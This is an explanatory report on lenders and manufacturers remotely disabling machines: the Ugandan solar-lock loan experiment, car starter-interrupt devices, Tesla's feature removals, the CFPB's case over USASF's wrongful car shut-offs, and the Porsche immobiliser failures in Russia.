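*Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) tested a remote lock against a proper control. Digital collateral is a financed device that the lender can lock remotely until the borrower pays, without repossessing it. The working-paper version (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) describes the design in detail.

The lender was Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Its most popular system produced 10 watts, enough to power LED lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers who had paid off their system could borrow cash for school fees, using the system as collateral again.

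In May 2019 the researchers texted 27,081 customers who had finished paying for their systems, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan. The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), about 6 percent of average annual household income. A borrower paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings, received a week of free light, and then owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days. The median household paid 92 percent annual interest, which is high but not unusual for small loans in Uganda.

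The researchers assigned the 3,300 customers at random to three loan groups and a control group:

| Group | What the household heard before accepting | Lock in use during the loan? | Share that took a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | The system will lock if you miss payments | Yes | 44% |
| Surprise unsecured | The system will lock if you miss payments | No | 46% |
| Unsecured | The system will not lock | No | 51% |
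| Control | No offer | No loan offered | 9%, on their own initiative |

The surprise group helps separate two ways a lock can raise repayment. A lock may deter people who expect to default, leaving a more reliable group of borrowers. It may also give the same borrower a stronger reason to pay. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard, and a lock may reduce both. Comparing only the secured and unsecured groups mixes the two effects.

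Households in the secured and surprise groups had all accepted a loan that they expected to come with a lock, so they should be similar. Only the secured group actually faced the lock, so any difference in repayment between the two groups measures the lock's incentive effect. The surprise and unsecured groups both borrowed without a lock, but the surprise group had been willing to accept one, so the difference in their repayment measures selection.

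Borrowers with unsecured loans repaid 62 percent of the principal on average, and the lock raised this by 11 percentage points. After 200 days, 66 percent of secured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 47 percent of unsecured borrowers, so the lock lowered default by 19 points. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the incentive and one-third from selection. That split is less certain than the total because the selection effect was not statistically significant. The design called for telling households in the surprise group about the missing lock only after they had paid the deposit, but field staff told some of them earlier.

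Every borrower received text messages before, on and after the due date, whether or not the system could lock, so reminders don't explain the result. PassTime's device, by contrast, counts down and beeps as well as stopping the car. Some drivers may only have needed reminding, which is a further reason to doubt PassTime's figure.

In the published version, the lock raised the lender's annual rate of return by 49 percentage points. In the working paper, the increase was 38 points, and the secured loans still lost 3.7 percent a month, compared with 6.9 percent for the unsecured ones. To get a large enough sample, the researchers had accepted riskier customers than Fenix normally did and offered them larger loans. Fenix's own school-fee loans from 2018, made to customers it had chosen more strictly, earned 5.1 percent a month. So even with a lock, Fenix had to choose its borrowers carefully.

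The median household with a secured loan had its electricity locked for 50 of the first 200 days. Some of those days did the family little harm, because it could skip a payment when it didn't need electricity. On other days it presumably wanted light and had no money. The lender got nothing from the electricity the household lost, whereas a lender that repossesses a machine can sell it.

Gertler and colleagues explain who responds to a lock with a simple model. Let *v* be what the electricity is worth to a household, *p* the payment due, and λ the share of the electricity's value that the lock takes away, from 0 for no lock to 1 for a complete one. A household that has the money pays if

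λ*v* ≥ *p*.

Suppose a family values a period of electricity at 4,000 shillings and owes 3,000 for it. Under a complete lock, it would lose 4,000 by not paying, so it pays. If the lock removed only half the value, the family would lose 2,000, so it would do better not to pay. A family that has lost its income cannot pay under either lock, but it loses twice as much under the complete one.

A stronger lock therefore lets the lender collect more from borrowers who can pay, but it does more harm to those who can't. In the model, a partial lock can be best for borrowers and the lender together, even though a complete lock gets more people to pay.

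### What carries over to American car loans

Starter-interrupt devices probably raise repayment too. The model predicts a larger effect when people value the machine more, and a car is worth more to most American borrowers than a few lamps and a radio are to a Ugandan household. The experiment fits that prediction, since after 150 days the lock had raised repayment by 10 points more among households with an above-median willingness to pay for electricity than among the rest.

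The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Without the lock, there would have been almost no enforcement in Uganda, since Fenix took back the system in fewer than 5 percent of defaults. An American lender can repossess the car, so a borrower already has a strong reason to pay, and a starter interrupt can only add to it.

The American loans are also longer, and the borrowers are less proven. Everyone in the Ugandan experiment had already paid off one loan to the same lender, and the new one ran for 100 days. Chyruk, Cox and colleagues studied US loans from buy-here-pay-here dealers in *Subprime Auto Lending* (2026). The average loan to a subprime borrower was about $15,400 over 55 months at 25 percent interest, and slightly more than half of the dealers' lending went to people with credit scores below 580. Over 55 months, many of these borrowers will lose a job or fall ill,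 and if they don't have the money, they can't pay even when the car is locked. But a device that costs $100 is less than 1 percent of such a loan, so it could be worth buying even if its effect were small.

Disabling a car, unlike disabling a lamp, can also stop the borrower from earning the money to pay. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, told Pew Charitable Trusts that many of her clients' payments fell due at the end of their pay period, when they had little money left. She said their cars were disabled most of the time, so they couldn't get to work. The model doesn't capture this effect, because it assumes that the lock doesn't change whether a household has an income.

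GPS also makes the comparison harder, because it helps an American lender find the car and resell it, whereas a locked solar system in a Ugandan village brings in nothing until the customer pays. Gertler and colleagues treat locking and repossession as separate powers with opposite effects on default, at least when the lender has no competitors and its customers have few savings. A more effective lock reduces default. But a lender that can recover more from repossession loses less when a customer defaults, so it sets a higher price, and more customers fail to pay.

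Repossession is still common among the dealers who rely on these devices most. In the third quarter of 2025, about 5 percent of their loan balances were in active repossession, nearly 17 times the rate for other car lenders. Their default rate was less than twice that of other lenders. Chyruk and colleagues' data don't show which cars had a device, so the figures can't separate the effect of starter interrupts from the effects of GPS or stricter dealers. But they give little support to the idea that disabling has replaced repossession.

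### Is the loan worth the lock?

Lenders defend the devices mainly by arguing that they make loans possible. A dealer who can stop a car risks less by lending to a buyer with poor credit or none. Nicole Munro, a lawyer who advises manufacturers of the devices, told Pew that they let a dealer "put someone in a better car, or in a car at all". For a borrower who falls behind, disabling may also be milder than repossession. Tom Hudson, another industry lawyer, pointed out to GBH that the borrower can get the car running again by paying what is due, without going to an impound lot or paying a repossession fee. According to Munro, in most states the shut-off doesn't go on the borrower's credit report either.

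The Ugandan results support the first part of this defence. Unsecured loans lost so much money that a commercial lender would not offer them, so a family's realistic alternative to a loan with a lock was usually no loan. In a household with three school-age children, being offered a loan raised each child's chance of enrolment from 88 to 91 percent and raised school spending per child by about 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that borrowers had to sell belongings or became less able to cope with financial shocks.

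In the United States, Lisa Stifler of the Center for Responsible Lending has challenged this defence. She told Lee, a reporter at Mother Jones, that interest rates should have fallen if the devices really lowered the risk, but subprime dealers still charged the maximum their states allowed. This is evidence against the claim that borrowers get cheaper loans. It is weaker evidence against the claim that more people get loans, because the devices may make it profitable to lend to riskier customers at the same rate.

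That is good for customers who can afford the car, but Atta-Krah argues that many cannot. A starter interrupt reduces what the lender loses on a default but doesn't show what the borrower earns, so a lender who accepts the device in place of a credit check will approve loans that are too large. He wants lenders to decide on the loan before considering the device. The losses on the secured loans in Uganda support his argument, since they came from lending to people Fenix would normally have screened out.

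A cash deposit does some of this screening without locking anything. A later study, *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2026), found that requiring a deposit reduced the number of borrowers but substantially improved repayment, partly because higher-risk borrowers stayed away. US dealers seem to have moved in the other direction. According to a white paper cited by CBS News, starter-interrupt devices let customers buy with smaller down payments. This helps people with no savings, but it removes one of the better tests of whether they will keep up with the payments.

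Erin Hayes, from North Carolina, forgot a car payment in 2013. She told Pew that her car beeped loudly and wouldn't start when she tried to leave work, 20 minutes from home, and that she hadn't known it had a kill switch. The lender turned the car on for one hour and said it would turn it off again if the money hadn't arrived by then. PYMNTS, a payments news site, retells a New York Times account of a mother who was three days late with a payment and couldn't drive her very sick child to hospital.

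These individual stories can't show how often such things happen, but they do show where the lock does the least good. Hayes had forgotten to pay, so a phone call might have been enough. Many of Romero's clients didn't have the money on the due date. Moving that date to just after payday would have helped them, and probably the lender, more than turning off the car.

In a survey by the dealers' association, only 1 percent of dealers said that customers had objected to the device when they bought the car. This is weak evidence that buyers consent, because the respondents were dealers, and buyers who think nobody else will lend to them have little reason to object.

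### Phones as collateral

Phones have made the same kind of loan possible for much smaller sums. PayJoy, a San Francisco company, has sold phones on credit with a remote lock since 2016, and by 2023 it had a large business in Mexico. Like Fenix, it offers customers who have paid off their phone a second loan, in cash, secured by the same phone. Gertler and colleagues described locked phone loans as widespread in India by 2023, especially at Bajaj Finserv and TVS Credit, two of the largest consumer lenders. The Mexican telephone company Telmex gets a similar result without locking the device. It lends customers money for computers and can withdraw their internet service if they don't repay.

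Like a car, a phone should be effective collateral because people would find it hard to live without one. But locking a phone is riskier than locking a solar system. Fenix's customers paid by mobile money, which they could still do when their lamps were off. Locking the phone that a customer uses to pay could prevent the payment the lock is meant to produce, unless the payment app still works. Many people also need a phone to find work or reach their employer, so a lock could reduce their income even if it allows emergency calls, as Android's lock for financed phones does.

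### Ford's patent application and the Bronco video

A car manufacturer could do all this without a $100 box under the dashboard, because a modern car already has the wireless connection and software. Ford has applied for a patent on such a system. In *Ford wants to be able to shut down your air conditioner*, Smith (2023) reports that if a driver missed payments, the car might turn off its radio or air conditioning, beep continuously, or lock the driver out. According to TheBlaze, the car could also lift the lockout briefly for a drive to a medical facility, and a self-driving car could take itself to a repossession lot. Ford said it had no plans to use the system.

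The early steps in Ford's application would be gentler than a starter interrupt. In the Ugandan model, turning off the air conditioning would correspond to a λ near 0, and the driver could still get to work. That might suit borrowers better than a total lock, but a small penalty also gives them less reason to pay. The later steps are as severe as anything lenders do now.

Ford sells an anti-theft service called Start Inhibit. Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall* explains that the owner gets an alert when someone opens, starts or moves the car, and can then block the engine from starting until the driver enters a code from the owner's app. The block takes effect only after the car has stopped and the engine is off. After a free first year, the service costs $7.99 a month in the United States.

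The owner normally controls the block, but once the owner has reported a theft to the police, Ford's call centre can work with officers to trigger it. Ford therefore has the technical means to stop these cars from starting, and only its own rules and the law would prevent it from doing so over unpaid loans.

In July 2026 a Ford owner claimed in a viral video that the company had remotely shut down his new car on a busy expressway, in traffic moving at about 60 miles per hour (Wright, 2026, *Ford owner says his new car was remotely shut down*). According to WBAP's *Viral Ford Bronco Shutdown Claim Raises Questions About Remote Vehicle Controls* (2026), the video blamed a late payment on a Bronco, Ford denied the claim, and no evidence supported it. Start Inhibit also fits his account poorly, because Carscoops' list of the models that have it includes the Bronco Sport but not the Bronco, and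 the service would have let him keep driving until he next switched off the engine.

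## What has Tesla removed from cars after sale, and on what grounds?

Tesla has removed features from cars after selling them because its records showed no payment for them, because it considered them unsafe, or because the owner had broken its rules. Its terms also let it block services over unpaid bills. Whatever the reason, it matters whether the current owner had notice, had paid for the feature, and could appeal. None of the best-documented removals clearly meets all three conditions.

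### How a record controls what a car can do

Tesla has often put the same hardware into cars that it sold at different prices. *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars' Battery Life During Irma* (Korosec, 2017) describes Model S and Model X cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries that Tesla's software limited to 60 or 70. In September 2017 an owner in Florida who was preparing to flee Hurricane Irma asked Tesla to unlock the rest of the battery, and the company did so remotely. This gave a car limited to 60 kilowatt-hours up to a quarter more energy.

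The version a customer gets depends on the car's configuration record, which lists its hardware and the functions its software may use. Even Tesla's *Model X Owner's Manual* on the touchscreen varies with the features purchased, the configuration, the region and the software version.

To remove a feature, Tesla changes its record of the car's features and sends the car an update with the new settings. The cameras, motors and battery cells stay in place, but the software no longer offers the function. Tesla can restore it by reversing these steps. Removal therefore costs Tesla very little, even if the buyer paid thousands of dollars for the feature, and an error in the record can cause a fault in the car.

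### The Model S that Tesla auctioned in November 2019

The best-documented removal involved a 2017 Model S. Tesla had bought the car back under California's lemon law, which protects buyers of defective cars, because its central screen had developed a yellow border. Tesla sold it at auction to a dealership, United Traders, on 15 November 2019. Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* confirmed the sale date from the car's title and showed the window sticker, which listed two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), worth $8,000 together. Despite its name, FSD needs a driver who is watching the road.

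On 18 November Tesla audited the car remotely and decided it should have neither package. Tesla didn't tell the dealership, which kept advertising both. A man Jalopnik calls Alec bought the car on 20 December.

Accounts differ on when the packages disappeared. Electrek's *Tesla takes away Autopilot from used Model S sold through dealer* puts the update in January, while Mahoney's *Tesla disabling Autopilot features on used cars* (2020) puts it three days after Alec took ownership. The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020) cites a Tesla service invoice that dates it to 18 December, two days before the sale. The invoice is the best evidence because it comes from Tesla, and the dealer's recollection fits it. The dealer told Jalopnik that FSD had worked several times before a message about an Autopilot upgrade appeared and the feature vanished. Alec,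 who had already agreed to buy the car, test-drove it a few days later, and he and the dealer both assumed that the next update would fix the problem.

So Alec probably knew FSD wasn't working when he completed the purchase, but he didn't know Tesla had removed it on purpose. The dealership had no notice either. Tesla's disclosure form from the auction listed repairs the car needed but didn't mention Autopilot or FSD.

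Alec learned the reason in January, when he took the car to a Tesla service centre for those repairs. Customer support told him that the car was "incorrectly configured" and that his purchase history showed no payment for FSD. Tesla offered to sell him the features.

Some drivers had received Autopilot by mistake without paying. But a customer's purchase history is a poor test of whether a second-hand buyer has paid. Alec had paid the dealership, which had paid Tesla, and the listed packages had presumably raised the auction price. Electrek suggested that the records showed no customer payment because Tesla used to add Autopilot and FSD to used cars itself to increase their value.

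Tesla restored the features in February 2020, after Jalopnik's article, and told Alec there had been a miscommunication. It gave no public explanation. Engadget's *Tesla accused of abruptly pulling self-driving from a used Model S* reports that Tesla's representatives replied to questions but had nothing to share.

### Other owners caught by the audits

In March 2020 Jalopnik's *Tesla's Removal Of Features On Used Cars Appears To Be In Violation* described another owner, Brett, who had bought a 2018 Model X from Tesla itself. The car's menu and badge both listed Ludicrous Mode, a faster acceleration setting that originally cost $20,000. Brett then paid $5,000 for FSD. While confirming that payment, Tesla decided that he hadn't paid for Ludicrous Mode and removed it. When he complained, an employee replied that an exception "would not be fair to those who have paid for Ludicrous Mode".

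That argument is somewhat persuasive if Brett got for free what others had bought for $20,000, but Tesla had set the price and could have checked the configuration before selling him the car. The dealer who sold Alec's car said a relative's Model X had similarly lost Ludicrous Mode 60 days after that car's sale.

The audits also caused a problem for Michele, who had bought her Model 3 new and paid for Autopilot at a service centre. A Tesla service adviser told her by email that a "full-fleet audit" had caused the problem because she hadn't bought the feature online or through the app. If Tesla's audit could miss a payment at its own service centre, the lack of a payment record was weak evidence that a customer hadn't paid.

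Tesla's staff described a policy that would have ruled out these removals. Two call-centre representatives told Jalopnik that such features stay with a car for life, and The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Clearly Confused About Secondhand Vehicle Sales* (2020) reports that the customer hotline gave the same answer. Staff at a Tesla centre in northern England told The Next Web that the company would remove a feature only for safety or because a previous owner had modified the car. Given these answers, customers could hardly have had notice of the practice.

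### A battery set back from 90 to 60

In 2022 Tesla made a similar correction to a Model S built in 2013 with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery. InsideEVs' *Tesla Backtracks On Asking $4.5K To Unlock Model S Range* explains that Tesla had replaced the battery under warranty years earlier with a 90-kilowatt-hour one, probably because it had no smaller ones, and had let the owner use all of it. The car's third owner bought it as a 90-kilowatt-hour car. He later paid Tesla to upgrade its computer because the 3G network it used was closing. Tesla then called to say it had found and fixed a configuration error. The change limited the battery to 60 kilowatt-hours and reduced the car's range by about 80 miles. Tesla asked for $4,500 to restore the range.

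The story comes from Jason Hughes, who has a Tesla parts business and had the owner as a customer. He said he had confirmed it from logs. His Twitter thread of 26 July went viral, and the next day he reported that Tesla had restored the full battery for free. A day later, Tesla did the same for another owner in a similar position. Tesla did not publicly give its side.

Tesla's record was correct in one sense, since the company had supplied the larger battery as a warranty replacement and nobody had bought the upgrade. Electrek could see why a technician might reset the car but thought it inexcusable to charge an owner who could prove he had bought it as a 90. Tesla had made the car a 90, and for several years any buyer who tested it would have found that it was one.

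### What a second-hand buyer can't check

A buyer can test a feature, read the window sticker and photograph the menu, but can't see the purchase history that Tesla may consult later. An independent dealer may not know about a pending removal either; United Traders didn't. Brett lost Ludicrous Mode even after buying from Tesla, the only seller The Next Web advised people to buy used Teslas from.

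Tesla could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in writing which features pass to the next owner. Its Australian terms already say that Premium Connectivity, a data subscription, does not transfer to a later owner, and its *Terms of Use* say that credits for free charging at Superchargers, its fast-charging stations, end when the car is sold. Buyers who know this can offer less for the car. In 2020, Premium Connectivity was the only feature Engadget found tied to the user in Tesla's terms, so a buyer who read them had no reason to expect to lose Autopilot.

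### Updates that protected batteries and reduced range

In May 2019 Tesla sent Model S and Model X cars an update that changed how their batteries charged and managed heat. In a statement quoted by NBC DFW, the company said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" to protect the batteries and make them last longer. It told Electrek (2021) that only a small percentage of owners had lost range.

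One owner, David Rasmussen, had been tracking his battery's performance and sued in August 2019. His case came to cover 1,743 Model S cars in the United States. Their capacity was reduced by about 10 percent for three months and by 7 percent for another seven months, according to Green Car Reports, until Tesla sent out an update in March 2020 that restored the capacity as people drove. In July 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the case. Each owner would receive $625, a total of about $1.1 million, and the rest would go to lawyers and costs. By then 1,552 of the cars had their full battery voltage back and 57 had received new batteries. The settlement also required Tesla to maintain software that notifies owners of cars under warranty when the battery may need repair, according to *Class Action*.

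In Norway the dispute lasted seven years. Owners of older Model S cars with 85-kilowatt-hour batteries complained of slower charging and lost range. A court first awarded 30 owners 136,000 kroner each, about $16,000, because Tesla hadn't responded to the suit. Tesla said it hadn't known about the case and won a retrial. InsideEVs' *Tesla To Pay $14,000 To Owners In Norway For Charging, Range Drop* reported that Tesla admitted there that it had reduced charging speed and range to protect the batteries. Tesla denied that this justified compensation, but the court still awarded each owner 130,000 kroner, according to Electrek.

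Later awards were smaller. Drive Tesla Canada's *Appeals court orders Tesla to pay compensation* reports that the Borgarting Court of Appeal ordered Tesla to pay 50,000 kroner to each of four owners, out of 118 with similar complaints. In April 2026 Norway's Supreme Court rejected Tesla's appeal, so Tesla must pay 115 owners 50,000 kroner (about €4,250) each, according to 32cars.ru (2026). That comes to 5.75 million kroner before interest. ClubAlfa's *Fifty thousand crowns for a snail’s pace* puts the total with interest and legal fees above 20 million kroner, although the dollar figure it gives matches only the damages.

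A safety risk can justify acting before every owner has agreed, because the battery remains dangerous while they decide. Who should bear the loss is a separate question. These owners had paid for the range and charging speed that Tesla reduced, and those who wanted compensation had to sue.

Fortune (2023) describes another American suit, in which the plaintiffs allege that automatic updates cut the range of Model S and Model X cars by at least 20 percent. They also say that owners would have to pay a third party $500 to $750 to reverse the change. The alleged loss of range is at least twice the largest loss in the 2021 settlement.

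### Fast charging on crashed cars

Tesla has a stronger safety argument for crash-damaged cars, because fast charging sends a lot of power through parts that may no longer be sound. Electrek's *Tesla now disables Supercharging in salvaged vehicles* (2020) published a memo to employees about cars with salvage titles, which US states generally issue after an insurer writes a car off. According to the memo, fast charging on these cars was "permanently disabled", including at other companies' chargers. Tesla already offered to inspect these cars' high-voltage parts, but staff couldn't change a car's status once Tesla had listed it as "unsupported".

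Tesla disabled fast charging in these cars themselves, so the block applied even at the fast charger Hughes had built at home, according to autoevolution. The cars could still charge slowly. Tesla could instead have refused them only at its own stations, which would have been service withdrawal.

In 2021 Tesla restored fast charging to salvaged cars, apparently by mistake, and withdrew it a week later. Owners got a real way to appeal in 2022. According to Electrek's *Tesla to allow salvaged vehicles back on Supercharger network*, a car must pass two inspections, and the owner pays for any diagnosis and repairs. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor-in-chief, later told CBS News that Tesla had charged $2,000 for inspection when he last checked.

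An inspection is a reasonable remedy for a damaged car, but it shouldn't be necessary for one wrongly recorded as salvaged. In 2023 Tesla disabled fast charging on Erine Erickson's Model 3 while replacing its battery under warranty. Carfax, a vehicle-history service, had listed the car as salvaged because of an insurer's mistake, although it had only been in a minor collision. Erickson sent Tesla proof and Carfax corrected its record, but Tesla restored fast charging only after she had sent more than 30 emails and a television station had intervened (Arizona's Family, *Tesla blocks woman from charging her car*, 2023).

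Daniel Boycott's case is less clear. He bought a used 2022 Model 3 from a dealer and discovered at a Supercharger that Tesla classed it as salvaged. The dealership said state police had confirmed that the car's title was clean. But CBS News' *Man buys used Tesla only to discover it's banned from Supercharger network* reported that photographs showed more than minor damage and that a Tesla technician thought the repair was shoddy. Tesla may have been right about the danger. Still, Boycott had no notice of the Supercharger ban when he bought the car, and he talked of paying about $10,000 for inspection and repairs. The other carmakers and charging networks that replied to CBS News said they had no such ban.

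Tesla's *Preparing a Total Loss Vehicle for Transport* requires a collision centre to give the customer a copy of a salvage document, but includes no step for informing the next owner if that customer sells the car. We Got This Covered's *Tesla’s ‘massive switcheroo’ creates consumer nightmare* retells a Reddit post by someone who used a Supercharger after buying a car but lost access and the warranty months later, without a call, email or alert. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with a call reported by Torque News, in which a Tesla adviser said that Supercharging "gets automatically turned off" when Tesla treats a car as salvaged. Tesla could just as easily notify the owner automatically.

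### Unpaid bills

Tesla's terms also allow it to act over unpaid bills. If a customer doesn't pay an undisputed overdue amount, Tesla may limit or block the car's use of "the related services". It may withdraw free Supercharging over unpaid charging fees. Its US agreement for FSD subscriptions lets it suspend the service when a subscriber stops paying. None of these clauses mentions stopping the car itself.

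These clauses are easier to defend than the audits, because a subscriber knows the price and has stopped paying it. The FSD agreement also lets a customer contest a decision by complaining in writing and, if that fails after 60 days, going to arbitration. Small claims court is another option. But Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment. The Australian terms for Premium Connectivity are harsher. Tesla may suspend the service without warning for any reason, and a customer who then pays the debt has no right to have the service restored.

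### Cars with unauthorised FSD

In 2026 Tesla began disabling Full Self-Driving (FSD) on cars whose owners had unlocked it in countries where regulators hadn't approved it. The owners used devices costing about €500 that plug into the car's internal network and bypass its regional locks. According to Teslarati, more than 100,000 owners in China alone installed such modifications. In April Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* described reports from Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey that Tesla had remotely woken cars, detected the devices and removed FSD, leaving basic Autopilot.

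Tesla told owners that the devices broke its terms, endangered the car's safety systems and exposed it to hackers. It also warned that it might refuse warranty repairs even if the device hadn't caused the damage. A message in the car, also reported by Carscoops, said that Tesla had disabled some functions as a precaution. The message came after the removal, so drivers had no chance to unplug the device first. It said that some features might return after an update, but some owners in China received permanent bans.

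Tesla's safety argument is strong here, because regulators had not approved the software for those roads. Owners who had never bought FSD lost nothing they had paid for. But the bans also covered people who had bought it, and Tesla gave no refunds. In South Korea, some owners had paid more than $6,000 for FSD on Chinese-made cars that aren't eligible to use it there. Tesla could have protected other road users by blocking FSD until regulators approved it or the owner removed the device. A permanent ban also punishes the owner, and someone who bought FSD outright loses far more than a monthly subscriber who did the same thing.

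South Korean owners may also face prosecution, as the law allows up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $13,200) for unauthorised modifications. Authorities referred cases to the police after reports of 85 unauthorised activations, mainly on Chinese-made cars, according to the OECD's *Illegal Activation of Tesla FSD AI System in South Korea* (2026).

Some of the owners Tesla banned from FSD may have got it back in late August, according to Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026). The report comes from a vendor's blog and cites a post by Whole Mars Catalog, an account that promotes FSD, so it is weak evidence that Tesla has changed its policy or that banned owners can now appeal.

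## How often does remote disabling stop the wrong machine, or stop it at the wrong time?

No one has published an error rate for remote disabling across different systems. Tesla's audits wrongly removed features from some cars, for example, but Tesla hasn't said how many. Even the number of remote disabling devices in cars bought with loans is uncertain.

A false activation is the disabling of a machine that did not meet the seller's own conditions for disabling. Dividing the number of false activations by all disablings gives the share that were mistakes, while dividing it by all the machines that should have kept working gives an honest owner's risk of losing the use of a machine by mistake. These rates can differ enormously, and companies that know the totals have little reason to publish them.

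### Borrowers who had paid

The best count of mistaken disabling comes from USASF Servicing, a company in Georgia that collected loan payments for U.S. Auto Sales, a buy-here-pay-here chain with 39 dealerships in the south-eastern United States. From March 2016, almost all the chain's cars had starter-interrupt devices. USASF's rule was to sound warning beeps for the first four days after a missed payment and disable the car once the payment was five days late, unless the borrower had promised to pay. The beeps lasted ten seconds and sounded whenever the driver turned the car on or off.

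In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued USASF for breaking this rule, among other things. According to CFPB's *Complaint* (2023), USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016 and sent false warnings more than 71,000 times. At least 5,200 of these disablings affected borrowers who were not in default or had promised to pay, and at least 1,500 more came after USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car. USASF admitted the totals to CFPB and blamed programming errors, human error and miscommunication between systems for the wrongful disablings.

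That is roughly 30 errors a day over about seven years, including three disablings. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Timothy Jones, a former collections manager at the company, told investigators it got 30 to 40 calls a day about kill-switch problems. The two figures match partly by luck, since some callers had presumably missed payments and some people whose cars beeped in error wouldn't have called. Still, his account makes the official count more believable.

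The complaint only hints at how many customers USASF had. Between February 2017 and August 2021, around 64,000 U.S. Auto Sales customers bought an add-on that covers part of the loan if the car is written off. Other customers didn't buy it, and USASF could wrongly disable the same car more than once, so probably fewer than 12 percent of customers ever had their car wrongly disabled. The CFPB did not publish the total number of disablings, so the share that were mistakes is unknown.

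The count of 7,500 probably also leaves out borrowers who were late only because of USASF's billing errors. The company charged people twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, and from 2019 it took more than 120 days on average to correct the error. Some borrowers fell behind as a result. If USASF then disabled their cars, its records showed a late payment, so it was following its rule.

USASF admitted to 78 wrongful repossessions, about one for every 96 wrongful disablings. It normally waited until a borrower was 60 days late before repossessing, and an agent then had to fetch the car. It could disable a car by electronic command once the borrower was five days late, which left much less time for anyone to notice a mistake. These figures don't show which action had the higher error rate, since USASF may have disabled far more cars than it repossessed, but they are consistent with NCLC's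 warning about how readily lenders may disable cars.

Ingrid Jackson, one of the customers, had set up automatic payments. When her Nissan wouldn't start one afternoon in autumn 2022, a neighbour tried to jump-start it and she bought a new battery before calling the company. An agent told her the company had disabled the car by mistake. By then she had missed her shift. The contract disclosed the device, but Jackson said she hadn't realised her car had one. A driver who doesn't know about the device will look for a mechanical fault first, so the mistake takes longer to correct.

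It took even longer at night, because USASF's customer line closed in the evening. One woman stopped running errands after 5 p.m. in case her car wouldn't start again. Another made extra payments to be sure her son could get home from basketball games. Jones said that executives knew the system didn't work but didn't want to pay for a new one, and he came to see the shut-offs as "a ploy to get people to pay more". But the errors could have persisted without a ploy, because they cost the company little and sometimes brought in money early, so it had a weak incentive to fix them.

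USASF filed for bankruptcy about three weeks after CFPB sued and never answered the complaint. This default counted as an admission of the alleged facts, so the court found USASF liable without a trial to test them. But in the *Opinion and Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, Judge Victoria Calvert refused to rely on the flat sums CFPB's lawyers had proposed, $500 for each wrongful disabling and $100 for each day of false beeps, without expert evidence that they were representative.

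CFPB then supplied an expert, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, in its *Order* (2024), put the harm at $3.8 million for the disablings and $21.3 million for the false warnings. At $100 a day, $21.3 million covers about 212,500 days of beeping, or three days for each false warning. CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* puts the whole judgment, including the billing and repossession claims, at $32.6 million for consumers and a $10 million penalty. The company is bankrupt and will probably pay little of it, but customers may eventually get something from a federal relief fund.

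Other lenders may have made the same mistakes. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) reports that inspections in the first half of that year found errors in loan servicers' internal systems that had disabled cars or set off beeps when borrowers were not past due. Some cars beeped for several days. CFPB gave no counts or names, and it writes "servicers" in the plural even when a finding concerns a single company. The same issue describes double billing for insurance and missing refunds on add-ons, both of which CFPB later alleged against USASF. The two documents may therefore describe some of the same errors, so they should not count as separate evidence.

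### The Porsches that wouldn't start in Russia

USASF's mistakes came from its records and the systems that acted on them. But a machine that locks whenever it loses a signal can stop even when every record is right. From 28 November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities wouldn't start, or stalled soon after starting. That estimate comes from owners, dealers and Telegram channels, and nobody seems to have published an exact count.

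The fault was in the Vehicle Tracking System (VTS), a factory-fitted alarm unit that uses satellite positioning and a mobile connection. It can block the starter or the ignition and cut off the fuel. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said that service requests had jumped as cars lost the connection, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*. According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the VTS treated the loss of reception as jamming or theft and switched on the immobiliser. CarExpert (2025) quotes a driver in St Petersburg who went to collect a takeaway and came back to a car that wouldn't start.

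Some owners got their cars running by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours, and others by rebooting or disabling the alarm. Rolf's mechanics reset the units and removed them. Many of the restarted cars failed again.

According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche told a German car magazine that the affected cars were a country-specific version for which Porsche AG, the parent company, was not responsible. Porsche also said that cars in other markets did not have the problem. It had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022 but still owned three subsidiaries there. Its Russian importer reportedly acknowledged the fault, but neither the importer nor Porsche seems to have offered owners a repair.

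Reports disagree about which models stopped. The Moscow Times quoted Rolf as saying that the failure affected all models and engine types. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) reports that Rolf's customer service manager, Yulia Trushkova, saw no correlation with model or engine. Rude Vulture's *Porsche issues statement after cars driven across Russia are bricked* quotes her as saying that there was "no connection for all models and types of internal combustion engines". All three may be translations of one sentence, because the Russian word *svyaz* can mean either a correlation or a radio link. The reference to combustion engines might also be why SQ Magazine reported that electric and hybrid Porsches were unaffected.

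The Russian car magazine Avto.ru found that most complaints came from owners of Cayennes, Macans and Panameras, and that the problem was common in cars built before 2020 with an older VTS unit. This is compatible with Trushkova's account if she meant that any model with the older unit could fail.

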